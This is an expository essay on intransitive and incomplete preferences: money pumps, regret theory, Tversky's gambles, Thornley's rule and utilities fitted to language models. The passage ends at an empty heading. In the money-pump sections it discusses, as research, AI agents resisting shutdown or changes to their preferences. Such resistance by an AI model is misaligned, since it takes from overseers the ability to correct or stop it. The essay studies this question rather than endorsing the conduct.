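### A cycle still has an unbeaten lottery

In the simplest cycle, the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, all equally strongly, so

φ(a, b) = φ(b, c) = φ(c, a) = 1.

Every outcome loses to another one. But consider the lottery that gives each of the three with probability 1/3. Its net preference over a is

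⅓·φ(a, a) + ⅓·φ(b, a) + ⅓·φ(c, a) = 0 − ⅓ + ⅓ = 0,

and the calculation for b and c is the same. The agent is therefore indifferent between this lottery and every other lottery over the three outcomes, so none of them beats it.

If the three preferences differ in strength, each outcome's probability in the unbeaten mixture should be proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates who vote on budget proposals, where φ is the size of the majority. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The unbeaten mixture gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3.

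An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite number of outcomes. Suppose two players each pick a lottery, and the second pays the first φ(L, M). The rules treat the players alike, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, each has an unbeaten lottery, one that loses nothing on average whatever the other picks. In rock, paper, scissors, a player can do this by choosing at random. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) applies the existence of unbeaten lotteries to fair division. It proves that objects can always be distributed by lottery so that nobody prefers another person's chances, even if some people's preferences are intransitive.

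However, if the agent must choose a, b or c outright rather than a lottery over them, it will prefer another of the three to whichever it chooses. Whether somebody could profit by trading with the agent is a separate question.

### How lottery choices reveal the problem

The ranking of certain outcomes may look perfectly normal when no utility function fits the agent's choices between lotteries. Suppose

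φ(a, b) = 3, φ(b, c) = 1 and φ(a, c) = 1.

The agent ranks a first, b second and c third. But if φ(x, y) were u(x) − u(y), then φ(a, c) would have to be 3 + 1 = 4.

An observer who doesn't know this looks for the chance of a that makes a gamble between a and c exactly as good as b. If G(p) gives a with probability p and c otherwise, then

φ(G(p), b) = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

which is zero when p is 1/4. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that b has a utility of 0.25 on a scale from 0 for c to 1 for a.

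The observer then replaces b with a coin toss between b and c. Since b is as good as a 25% chance of a, independence predicts that the toss is as good as a 12.5% chance. But

φ(G(p), toss) = ½·(4p − 1) + ½·p = ½·(5p − 1),

which is zero when p is 0.2. The gap between 12.5% and 20% is large enough to show up in an experiment.

These two answers are enough to recover φ. Write p for the first and q for the second. In general,

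p/(1 − p) = φ(b, c)/φ(a, b), and

q = φ(b, c) / (φ(a, b) + φ(b, c) + φ(a, c)).

If we set φ(b, c) = 1, the first answer gives φ(a, b) = 3. The second shows that the three values of φ add up to 5, so φ(a, c) = 1. The formulas also show that q is half of p, as independence requires, only when φ(a, c) = φ(a, b) + φ(b, c), which is the condition for a utility function to exist.

This agent violates independence, but its preferences between lotteries over a, b and c are still transitive. They can be represented by giving a, b and c utilities of 1, 1 and 0 and weights of 1, 4 and 1, then scoring each lottery by its average utility divided by its average weight. Outcome b scores 1/4, and an even toss between b and c scores 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Ranking the lotteries by score matches all of the agent's preferences, so they cannot form a cycle. Soo Hong Chew introduced this kind of representation in 1983,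 and Brandl and Brandt note that adding transitivity to their three conditions leads to it.

With four outcomes, cycles can appear among lotteries even when the ranking of the outcomes is transitive. Suppose an agent ranks a, b, c and d in that order, and prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. In Brandl and Brandt's example, the agent compares

- c for certain,
- a 2/5 chance of a and otherwise d, and
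- a 3/5 chance of b and otherwise d.

Getting c for certain is better than the lottery with a in 3/5 of cases. The lottery with a does better than the lottery with b in 10/25 of cases and worse in 9/25, and they tie when both give d. The lottery with b does better than c in 3/5 of cases. An observer who had checked only preferences among the four outcomes would have found no intransitivity.

### Splitting φ into a utility function and a cycle

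Even when no utility function fits exactly, an observer can look for the one that comes closest. Setting u(x) to the average of φ(x, y) over all outcomes y, including x itself, makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In the example,

u(a) = (0 + 3 + 1)/3 = 4/3,

u(b) = (−3 + 0 + 1)/3 = −2/3, and

u(c) = (−1 − 1 + 0)/3 = −2/3.

Subtracting the differences in fitted utility from φ leaves a pure cycle.

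| Comparison | φ | Difference in fitted utility | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b over c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c over a | −1 | −2 | 1 |

φ(L, M) is an average, so the cyclic part can't change it by more than that part's largest entry. The fitted utility therefore predicts the agent's choice correctly whenever the expected fitted utilities of two lotteries differ by more than 1. It correctly ranks a above b and c, but it ranks b and c equally, although the agent prefers b to c.

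The fit is better when the remainder is small compared with the differences in utility. If φ(a, b) = 2.1, φ(b, c) = 1.1 and φ(a, c) = 2.9, the fitted utilities of a, b and c are 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3, and the remainder is only 0.1. According to the fitted utilities, b is as good as a 33.3% chance of a and otherwise c. The true figure is 34.4%, which is close enough that for most purposes the agent can be treated as having a utility function.

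At the other extreme, the fitted utility is zero for every outcome in the simple cycle with equal strengths. An observer who reported that the agent finds these outcomes equally good would be wrong about every pair. The fitted utility can still be useful if the cycle is only part of the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent also prefers each of a, b and c to a fourth outcome d, with φ equal to 10. The fitted utility correctly puts d 10 below each of the others, but it does not capture the cycle among a, b and c.

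Another reason for caution is that the fitted difference between u(b) and u(c) depends on which other outcomes the observer considers, whereas under expected utility the difference doesn't. In the example, b and c have equal fitted utilities only because a beats b by more than it beats c. If the observer leaves a out, b's fitted utility is one unit higher than c's.

### Regret theory

In the early 1980s Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down. Suppose the outcome of each option depends on a state of the world s, with probability π(s). In regret theory, the agent prefers f to g exactly when

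the sum over all states of π(s)·φ(f(s), g(s)) is positive.

*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) gives axioms for a general version in which each state leads to a lottery. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory and skew-symmetric bilinear utility coincide when the two options depend on independent chance events. They can differ when both options depend on the same event, as in an example from Fishburn with four equally likely states.

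| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| g | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| h | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| k | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

All four options give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent among them. But f pays $1,000 more than g in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. If φ counts only which prize is larger, the person prefers f to g, and by the same reasoning g to h, h to k, and k to f. If φ squares the difference in thousands of dollars and keeps its sign, f scores 3·1 − 9 = −6 against g. The cycle then runs the other way, because this second person gives more weight to missing out on the $10,000 in the fourth state than to gaining $1,000 in each of the other three.

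To measure φ, an observer must therefore know which prizes occur together, not just each option's prizes and their probabilities.

The fear of a large regret can also explain Allais's choices, even when the gambles are independent. Set the net preference for $1 million over nothing at 1, and for $5 million over $1 million at 0.05. Under expected utility, the net preference for $5 million over nothing would be 1.05. Suppose it is 1.2 instead, because missing out on $5 million and ending up with nothing is especially painful. For A, the certain million, against B,

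φ(A, B) = 0.01·1 − 0.10·0.05 = 0.005,

so the agent prefers A. For D, the 10% chance of $5 million, against C, the 11% chance of $1 million,

φ(D, C) = 0.10·0.11·0.05 + 0.10·0.89·1.2 − 0.90·0.11·1 ≈ 0.008,

so it prefers D.

### Keeping independence instead

Fishburn's theory allows cycles only when the agent violates independence. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) note in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that adding independence makes the preferences transitive and reduces the theory to expected utility. They instead keep independence and drop both completeness and transitivity.

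Their representation uses a collection of sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions. It works like this:

L ≽ M exactly when every coalition contains at least one function u with EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

In other words, L is at least as good as M unless every utility function in some coalition gives M a higher expected utility than L. Hara and colleagues prove that any preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if they satisfy independence and every lottery is at least as good as itself. If each coalition contains just one utility function, the rule reduces to the multi-utility representation of Dubra and colleagues.

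Three utility functions can produce a cycle.

| Function | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Let each pair of functions form a coalition. The agent prefers a to b because u₁ and u₃ both rank a above b, and no coalition has both members ranking b above a. For the same reason, it prefers b to c and c to a. These preferences are complete because any two of the coalitions share a member, as Hara and colleagues show. If the only coalitions were u₁ alone and u₂ alone, the agent would have a gap between a and b.

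The choices don't identify the coalitions. Adding a fourth coalition containing all three functions wouldn't change the choices, because it objects only when the smaller ones do.

If an agent has a strict cycle over all its outcomes, independence also rules out an unbeaten lottery, so for every lottery the agent could hold, it prefers some other. Any lottery over a, b and c gives at least one of them a positive probability. Moving that probability to the outcome the agent prefers to it produces a lottery that, by independence, the agent prefers to the original.

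Intransitive preferences can lead to measurement errors even when they contain no cycles. Hara and colleagues show that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence and contain no strict cycle can prefer one gamble to another but have a lower minimum selling price for it. An experimenter who ranked the two gambles by these prices, which are their certainty equivalents, would get the order wrong.

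### Tversky's experiment

The best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He expected people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the gamble with the larger prize, but to pay attention to large ones. He designed five gambles to elicit this behavior.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
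| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but to choose e over a. Each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weekly sessions.

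One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight students had a cycle of this kind in their majority choices. Another student explained that he picked the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

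Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. He calculated that five of the eight students showed statistically significant violations. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in the statistical test, after which only one violation remained significant.

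### Changing tastes can look like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anybody has intransitive preferences. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, at whichever available place is nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays her order of preference is the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is the library, the coffee shop and the alumni centre, and on Fridays it is the coffee shop, the alumni centre and the library. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her preferences are transitive every day.

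Differences between people can have the same effect. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), 31 people chose between snacks. Pooling their choices as if one person had made them all produced many violations of a stricter form of stochastic transitivity, but differences in taste were enough to explain every violation.

Changing tastes can't produce every pattern, however. Whenever a transitive ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The two comparisons must hold together at least P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1 of the time, so

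P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. The professor's choices just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a colleague takes the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third 70% of the time. These choices violate the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, but they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

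With five or fewer options and forced choices, a mixture of strict rankings can explain the choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds. Tversky's student with the 15% violated six of them. For example, the sum for gambles a, d and e is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the maximum of 1. But Regenwetter and colleagues found that violations of this size could easily occur by chance with 20 repetitions per pair. In their reanalysis, six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one did so clearly beyond chance, and another was borderline.

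They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices. The students saw an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, and did so in both sets with money. With the updated Tversky gambles, 14 of the 18 students satisfied every triangle inequality exactly, and 10 did with the second set.

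A good fit doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a half the time, and the reverse the other half, will choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. They will satisfy every triangle inequality without ever having a transitive ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data, though they see no need to assume one. The same problem arises in interpreting language models' choices, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies that a single noisy ranking can't explain.

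### Where the evidence stands

Later analyses of the choices made by Tversky's students are less favourable to transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2014 Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of the eight students. Their Bayesian method compares how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one predict the choices, rather than testing whether chance could explain the violations. Similar analyses of four replications found strong evidence against the inequalities for about a quarter of participants. *Risky decision making* (2016), by contrast, says that several of the replications failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

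Response times can help separate cycles from noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) extends the earlier result about choice frequencies and speed to agents whose preferences may be intransitive. Fast choices suggest a clear preference, so a cycle made up only of fast choices is hard to attribute to noise. By a rough count, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one experiment involved only fast choices, as did 90% in another. A stricter test, which assumes that larger differences in preference lead to faster choices, also found cycles that no transitive preferences with noise could explain. The most common cycles resemble Tversky's, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs, then reverse them all in one large step.

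Cycles seem less common outside experiments designed to produce them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people made transitive choices within every group of budget proposals. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) estimates that 7.7% of violations of standard consistency conditions depend on transitivity and that the rest are direct contradictions between two choices.

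An observer is less likely to mistake changing tastes for a cycle if they ask for all the comparisons at once and record the circumstances. If the professor's student estimated φ from the overall frequencies of her choices, he would find a pure cycle and a fitted utility of zero for every meeting place, but sorting the choices by weekday would give him three ordinary rankings.

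## Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it started with. Some researchers expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility because they think any other agent is liable to such losses. Critics point out that a simple rule about past choices prevents these losses, so an agent can avoid them and still keep its gaps.

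### Trading down across a gap

The traveller can't rank Bangkok against a gamble on Cardiff when the chance of Cardiff is between 60% and 80%. Let A be a ticket with a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, A− the same ticket with a 70% chance of Cardiff, and B a trip to Bangkok. She prefers A to A−, but can't rank either against B.

She starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A−. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she gives up five percentage points and gets nothing in return. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump, because it leaves the agent with something worse than what it could have kept.

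The loss counts against her preferences only if several other things are true:

- She knows in advance which offers are coming. Losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of bad preferences.
- When she has a gap between two options, she may choose either.
- Only the options still available matter. By the time she considers A−, she no longer has A, so it makes no difference that she once did.
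- Her preferences stay the same throughout.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the third assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and most of the dispute turns on it.

Even under these assumptions, the traveller isn't certain to lose. If she tosses a coin to decide each swap, she keeps A half the time and ends with B or A− a quarter of the time each. When she stops at B, the trader has only exchanged a trip to Bangkok for a ticket.

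### Why cycles are harder to defend

An agent with cyclic preferences has fewer ways to avoid being exploited. Suppose it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, and it starts with a. In the simplest money pump, a trader offers c for a, then b for c, then a−, a slightly worse version of a, for b. The agent prefers each item offered to the one it holds, but it can avoid ending up with a− by thinking ahead. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with a−. It prefers c to a−, so it refuses the second offer and keeps c.

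Gustafsson gets around this defence by changing the order of the offers. The agent now keeps a until it accepts an offer, and accepting any offer ends the trading. It is offered a−, then b, then c. If it reached the third offer, it would take c over a. So at the second offer it is choosing between b now and c later, and it takes b. At the first offer it is choosing between a− now and b later. If the payment is small enough, it still prefers a− to b, so it takes a−, even though it could have kept a without paying by refusing all three offers.

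The agent's preferences determine every step, so unlike the traveller, it can escape only by choosing something it likes less than another available option, for instance by keeping a when it could have c.

This argument rules out cycles of strict preference. Gustafsson extends it to cycles that include indifference, using the fact that if an agent is indifferent between two options, making one even slightly worse leads the agent to prefer the other. This may not happen when the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one of the options nor is indifferent between them, so the extension assumes completeness. The arguments for continuity and for the stronger forms of independence also assume completeness, so much of the case for expected utility needs a separate argument for completeness.

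### Why some researchers expect utility maximisers

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It describes a large family of "coherence theorems", under which an agent that doesn't defeat its own aims must behave as if it had consistent utilities, though it need not calculate with them. Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that people might never notice the lapses of a machine far more intelligent than they are.

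In one example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate explains her trades, since the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

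But Alice may have no settled rate. If her acceptable rates run from one and a half to five apples per orange, she has a gap at every trade, just as the traveller does. Her loss then shows that gaps can leave her worse off if she treats each trade in isolation, but not that she needs a single rate to avoid the loss.

### Thornley's rule

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that don't resist shutdown, replied that no theorem proves the claim the argument relies on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and isn't about losses. The "Dutch book" theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem in statistics connects expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse than some alternative, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

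Some readers objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that it is easy to prove an agent with a price for every swap will lose money if its preferences are cyclic. Thornley accepted that this is a theorem. But it rules out only cyclic preferences, and an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have a price for every swap.

Thornley then proposed a rule under which an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If the traveller swaps A for B, she has turned down A, so she refuses A− and keeps her trip to Bangkok. She has no preference between B and A−, so the rule doesn't make her choose something she likes less.

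Alice can use it too. After her first trade she has three oranges, and the second trade would leave her with two apples and two oranges. At five apples per orange, that bundle is worth 12 apples, while her original fruit was worth 13. At one and a half apples per orange, the new bundle is worth 5 apples and the original 9.5. She likes the new bundle less than the original at every acceptable rate, so she turns down the second trade and keeps her three oranges.

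The rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force a choice against the agent's preferences only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and the agent preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have given up X for two worse options.

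### The case for completing preferences in advance

Thornley's rule stops the agent from losing what it had, but the agent may still miss an improvement. Suppose the traveller starts with A−, and the trader offers to swap it for B, then to swap B for A. If she swaps only for options she prefers, she refuses the first offer and never gets A.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) base their argument on this kind of case, in which two friends, John and David, share a pizza and must both approve any change of topping.

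| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would both gain from a contract in which each sometimes gives up a veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni in some cases where they would have had mushroom.

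The traveller resembles a committee of two members, one whose utility function puts Bangkok at 0.6 and one whose utility function puts it at 0.8. Suppose she expects 90 holidays. In 30 she will start with A− and can swap it for B, and in the other 60 she will start with B and can swap it for A. If either member can veto a swap, she ends with 30 holidays of A− and 60 of B. If she instead commits to making every swap from A− to B and half the swaps from B to A, she ends with 30 of A and 60 of B. She goes to Bangkok as often as before, and 30 of her tickets are better.

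Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because an agent gains by committing itself to more complete ones. They acknowledge that the friends ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and that if the friends disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract both would accept. The utility function they construct is also only ordinal, so even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the agent satisfies independence or continuity when it chooses between lotteries.

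### Planning ahead

Thornley answered that the veto causes the missed gain. An agent with gaps in its preferences can instead compare whole plans and follow any plan that isn't worse than another available one. When the traveller starts with A−, her plans lead to A−, B or A. She prefers A to A−, so she rejects keeping A− and makes the first swap. She therefore has nothing to gain from a commitment.

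Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley's reply was to treat an uncertain plan as a lottery. Suppose that after the traveller swaps A− for B, there is a 50% chance that she can swap B for A. The plan of swapping, and then taking A if she can, has an expected utility of

- 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675 if Bangkok has a utility of 0.6, and
- 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.775 if it has a utility of 0.8.

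A− has a utility of 0.70, so she has a gap between the plan and A− and may choose either. If the second offer is more than two-thirds likely, both functions favour the plan and she makes the swap.

At 50%, keeping A− may still look wasteful, because the plan never gives her anything she likes less than A−. She gets either A, which is better, or B, which she can't rank against it. But a general requirement to prefer such plans would create a cycle. Let plus and minus signs mark slightly better and worse versions of A and B, and suppose she has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. The requirement would make her prefer

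1. B to an even chance of B− or A+,
2. that gamble to A,
3. A to an even chance of A− or B+, and
4. that gamble to B.

An agent that closed its gaps on this principle would become exploitable in the way that cyclic agents are.

An agent that doesn't look ahead will sometimes miss A, but since it doesn't know that A was available, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. The pressure to change them has to come from something that takes the whole sequence into account, such as a designer or a training process. Wentworth and Lorell mention both, and their argument is stronger in that setting, though how much a commitment helps depends on which offers are common. Suppose an agent that doesn't look ahead is equally likely to face two situations. In one, giving up A for B leads to an improved A, and in the other, giving up B for A leads to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement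 half the time, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin.

### A formal version

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that planning of this kind works in general. Petersen starts with a choice rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, then any option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen adds that the agent must not follow a remaining plan that was worse than another such plan available earlier. Once the traveller holds B, Bradley's rule permits both A− and B, but the added condition excludes A− because A, which is better, was available at the start.

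Petersen's agent needs only Suzumura-consistent preferences, which don't have to be transitive. Suzumura consistency means that if each option in a cycle is at least as good as the next, none is strictly better than the next. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. Under uncertainty, this result holds for agents that reason backwards from their later choices. It also holds for agents that make a new plan at each step, as long as the chance events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

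An agent that avoids losses this way might still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen denies this, and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will go, but it could equally have chosen the water. Wentworth objected that an AI system's behaviour after it has picked a plan is what matters for shutting it down. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same options again may choose differently. Wentworth's objection is sound for a single run, where the agent's behaviour may fit a complete ranking, but a ranking inferred from that run may not predict what the agent chooses in the next.

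Unexpected offers can narrow a gap. If the traveller chooses Bangkok over a 79% ticket and then unexpectedly gets a series of lower offers, she has to refuse them all. For the rest of that sequence, she has a free choice only about tickets between 79% and 80%. Petersen gives a limit on this narrowing for cases where outcomes fall into separate groups, and two outcomes are comparable only if they belong to the same group. In those cases, the agent can always choose freely among the best outcomes of the different groups. The traveller's outcomes don't divide up like this, because she can compare Bangkok with a 50% ticket, and a 50% ticket with a 70% one, but not Bangkok with the 70% ticket.

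### A pump that uses the agent's caution

Gustafsson agrees that the simple money pump doesn't force a loss. If the traveller ends with A−, she should regret her first choice, because that is when she gave up A. A cautious agent would therefore refuse to give up an option for a choice that might leave the agent with a worse version of that option, unless the choice also offered something better.

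Gustafsson then uses this caution against the agent. The traveller keeps her 75% ticket until she accepts an offer, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 70% ticket |
| 2 | A 65% ticket |
| 3 | Bangkok |
| 4 | Bangkok, minus a small fee |

At the fourth offer she might accept or keep her ticket, since she can't rank the two. At the third, she would therefore be cautious and take Bangkok rather than risk paying the fee. At the second, she might take the 65% ticket or wait for Bangkok. So at the first, she cautiously takes the 70% ticket rather than risk ending with the 65% one. She gives up five percentage points, although she would have lost nothing by refusing every offer.

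Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. If she turns down Bangkok, she won't later accept Bangkok minus a fee, and if she turns down the 70% ticket, she won't accept the 65% one. She can safely refuse all four offers.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. He concedes that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he sees no reason why it would. The traveller planned to avoid the fee only because she could have had Bangkok without it. By the fourth offer that option is gone, so it no longer matters that she once turned it down.

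This is a good objection to the claim that rationality requires Thornley's rule. But a prediction about AI depends on what agents will do. An agent that reliably follows the rule, and knows that it does, can refuse all four offers and keep its ticket, even if rationality doesn't require it to follow the rule.

### What exploitation implies about AI

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) separates the argument about AI into three claims: that agents who violate any of the four axioms can be exploited, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing that such AI maximises expected utility would help people predict what it does.

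Bales accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. That may be unwise, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

Bales also rejects the second claim. Its supporters usually argue that developers work hard to make AI systems capable and discard the less capable ones, so exploitable systems should disappear. The traveller's case suggests one reason for doubt, since she loses only if somebody makes the right offers in the right order. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how rarely this happens, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But it does matter for selection during development, which can act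 only on losses that occur.

Bales suggests that, for prediction, finding a formal model of how an AI system decides may matter less than finding out what goals, if any, it is likely to have. We can't predict whether the traveller will end up in Bangkok or Cardiff just from knowing that they maximise expected utility.

### Separate trials and long sequences

Under Thornley's rule, an agent's choice depends on what it has refused before, so it can choose differently between the same two options. Suppose the traveller tosses a coin when there is a gap in her preferences. In separate trials, where earlier offers don't count, she takes the 70% ticket over Bangkok half the time. In a sequence where she has already chosen Bangkok over a 75% ticket, she never takes the 70% ticket. An observer who saw only such sequences would conclude that she prefers Bangkok.

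The order of the offers also matters. Suppose she holds Bangkok, and the observer offers tickets one at a time without telling her what comes next. If the offers start at 61% and rise by one point each time, she has an 87.5% chance of accepting one by 63%. The observer would then put Bangkok's utility just above 0.6. If the offers start at 79% and fall, half the time she refuses the first one and must then refuse all the others, so the observer would put the utility above 0.79. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and in separate trials she would choose unpredictably across the whole range.

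A long sequence of choices can also serve as a sweetening test. Suppose the traveller gives up a 70% ticket to get Bangkok, swaps back, and then declines Bangkok with a free breakfast, and did not foresee the later offers at any point. No complete and transitive preferences fit all three choices.

The observer can test for Thornley's rule by asking the agent the same final question after different histories. Memory or a wish to appear consistent might also make her answers depend on the past, but under the rule, turning down an option should affect her later choices only when one of the new options is worse than the one she turned down.

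An observer can always find a utility function that fits an agent's choices if history can count as part of the outcome without limit. For example, the observer could treat "a 70% ticket after giving up a 75% one" as a separate and worse outcome than a 70% ticket. Gustafsson points out that without limits on such distinctions, the requirements of rationality would be compatible with any sequence of choices. The observer would then learn nothing from finding a utility function that fits.

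### If training removes only the losses

Suppose developers penalise an agent during training whenever it starts with A and ends with A−. The agent could avoid the penalty by ranking B above both tickets, below both or between them, or by keeping its gaps and following Thornley's rule. The penalty doesn't favour any of these over the others, so a lack of exploitable behaviour after training is not evidence of complete preferences. An observer would have to ask new questions and use the sweetening test to find out whether the gaps remain.

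Thornley's rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. If an AI system swaps A for B in one conversation and is offered A− in another, it can't apply the rule without a record of the first. Training that penalised losses across separate conversations would favour a fixed choice between B and A−, which would look like a preference to an observer. How far training completes an agent's preferences may therefore depend on how much the agent can remember. Even so, preferences could remain incomplete between options that never appear in training.

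The agent may not resist changes that fill the remaining gaps in its preferences. Agents often have a reason to resist changes to their preferences, because a changed agent would choose things that the present one likes less. Thornley acknowledged that this reason is absent when the change only fills a gap, since the traveller has nothing against becoming someone who always picks Bangkok over a 70% ticket. An observer who has recovered the set of utility functions that describes such an agent would have to recover that set again after any further training.

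## Do language models choose between lotteries as if they had a utility function?

Researchers have fitted utility functions to the choices of language models, and these functions predict many of the models' other choices, including some between lotteries. But a model's apparent attitude to risk depends on the wording of the question, the kind of gamble, and whether the model reasons before answering. Preferences fitted in one setting also don't always predict what the model does in another.

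### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 20 answers.

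There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about all of them. After a random first batch, a program fitted Thurstone's model, chose new pairs that had similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons, and repeated the process. Pairs with similar utilities are the most informative because the answers vary. With 20 answers, the highest share short of unanimity is 95%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. If all 20 answers agree, the observer learns only that the gap is probably large. The estimated distance between the kayak and the asteroid therefore depends on chains of closer comparisons and on the assumed shape of the noise.

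The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or changed the labels. A linear formula could predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, and it worked better in larger models. This suggests that the network contains information about the utilities, but not that it uses that information to choose.

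### Comparing lotteries with their prizes

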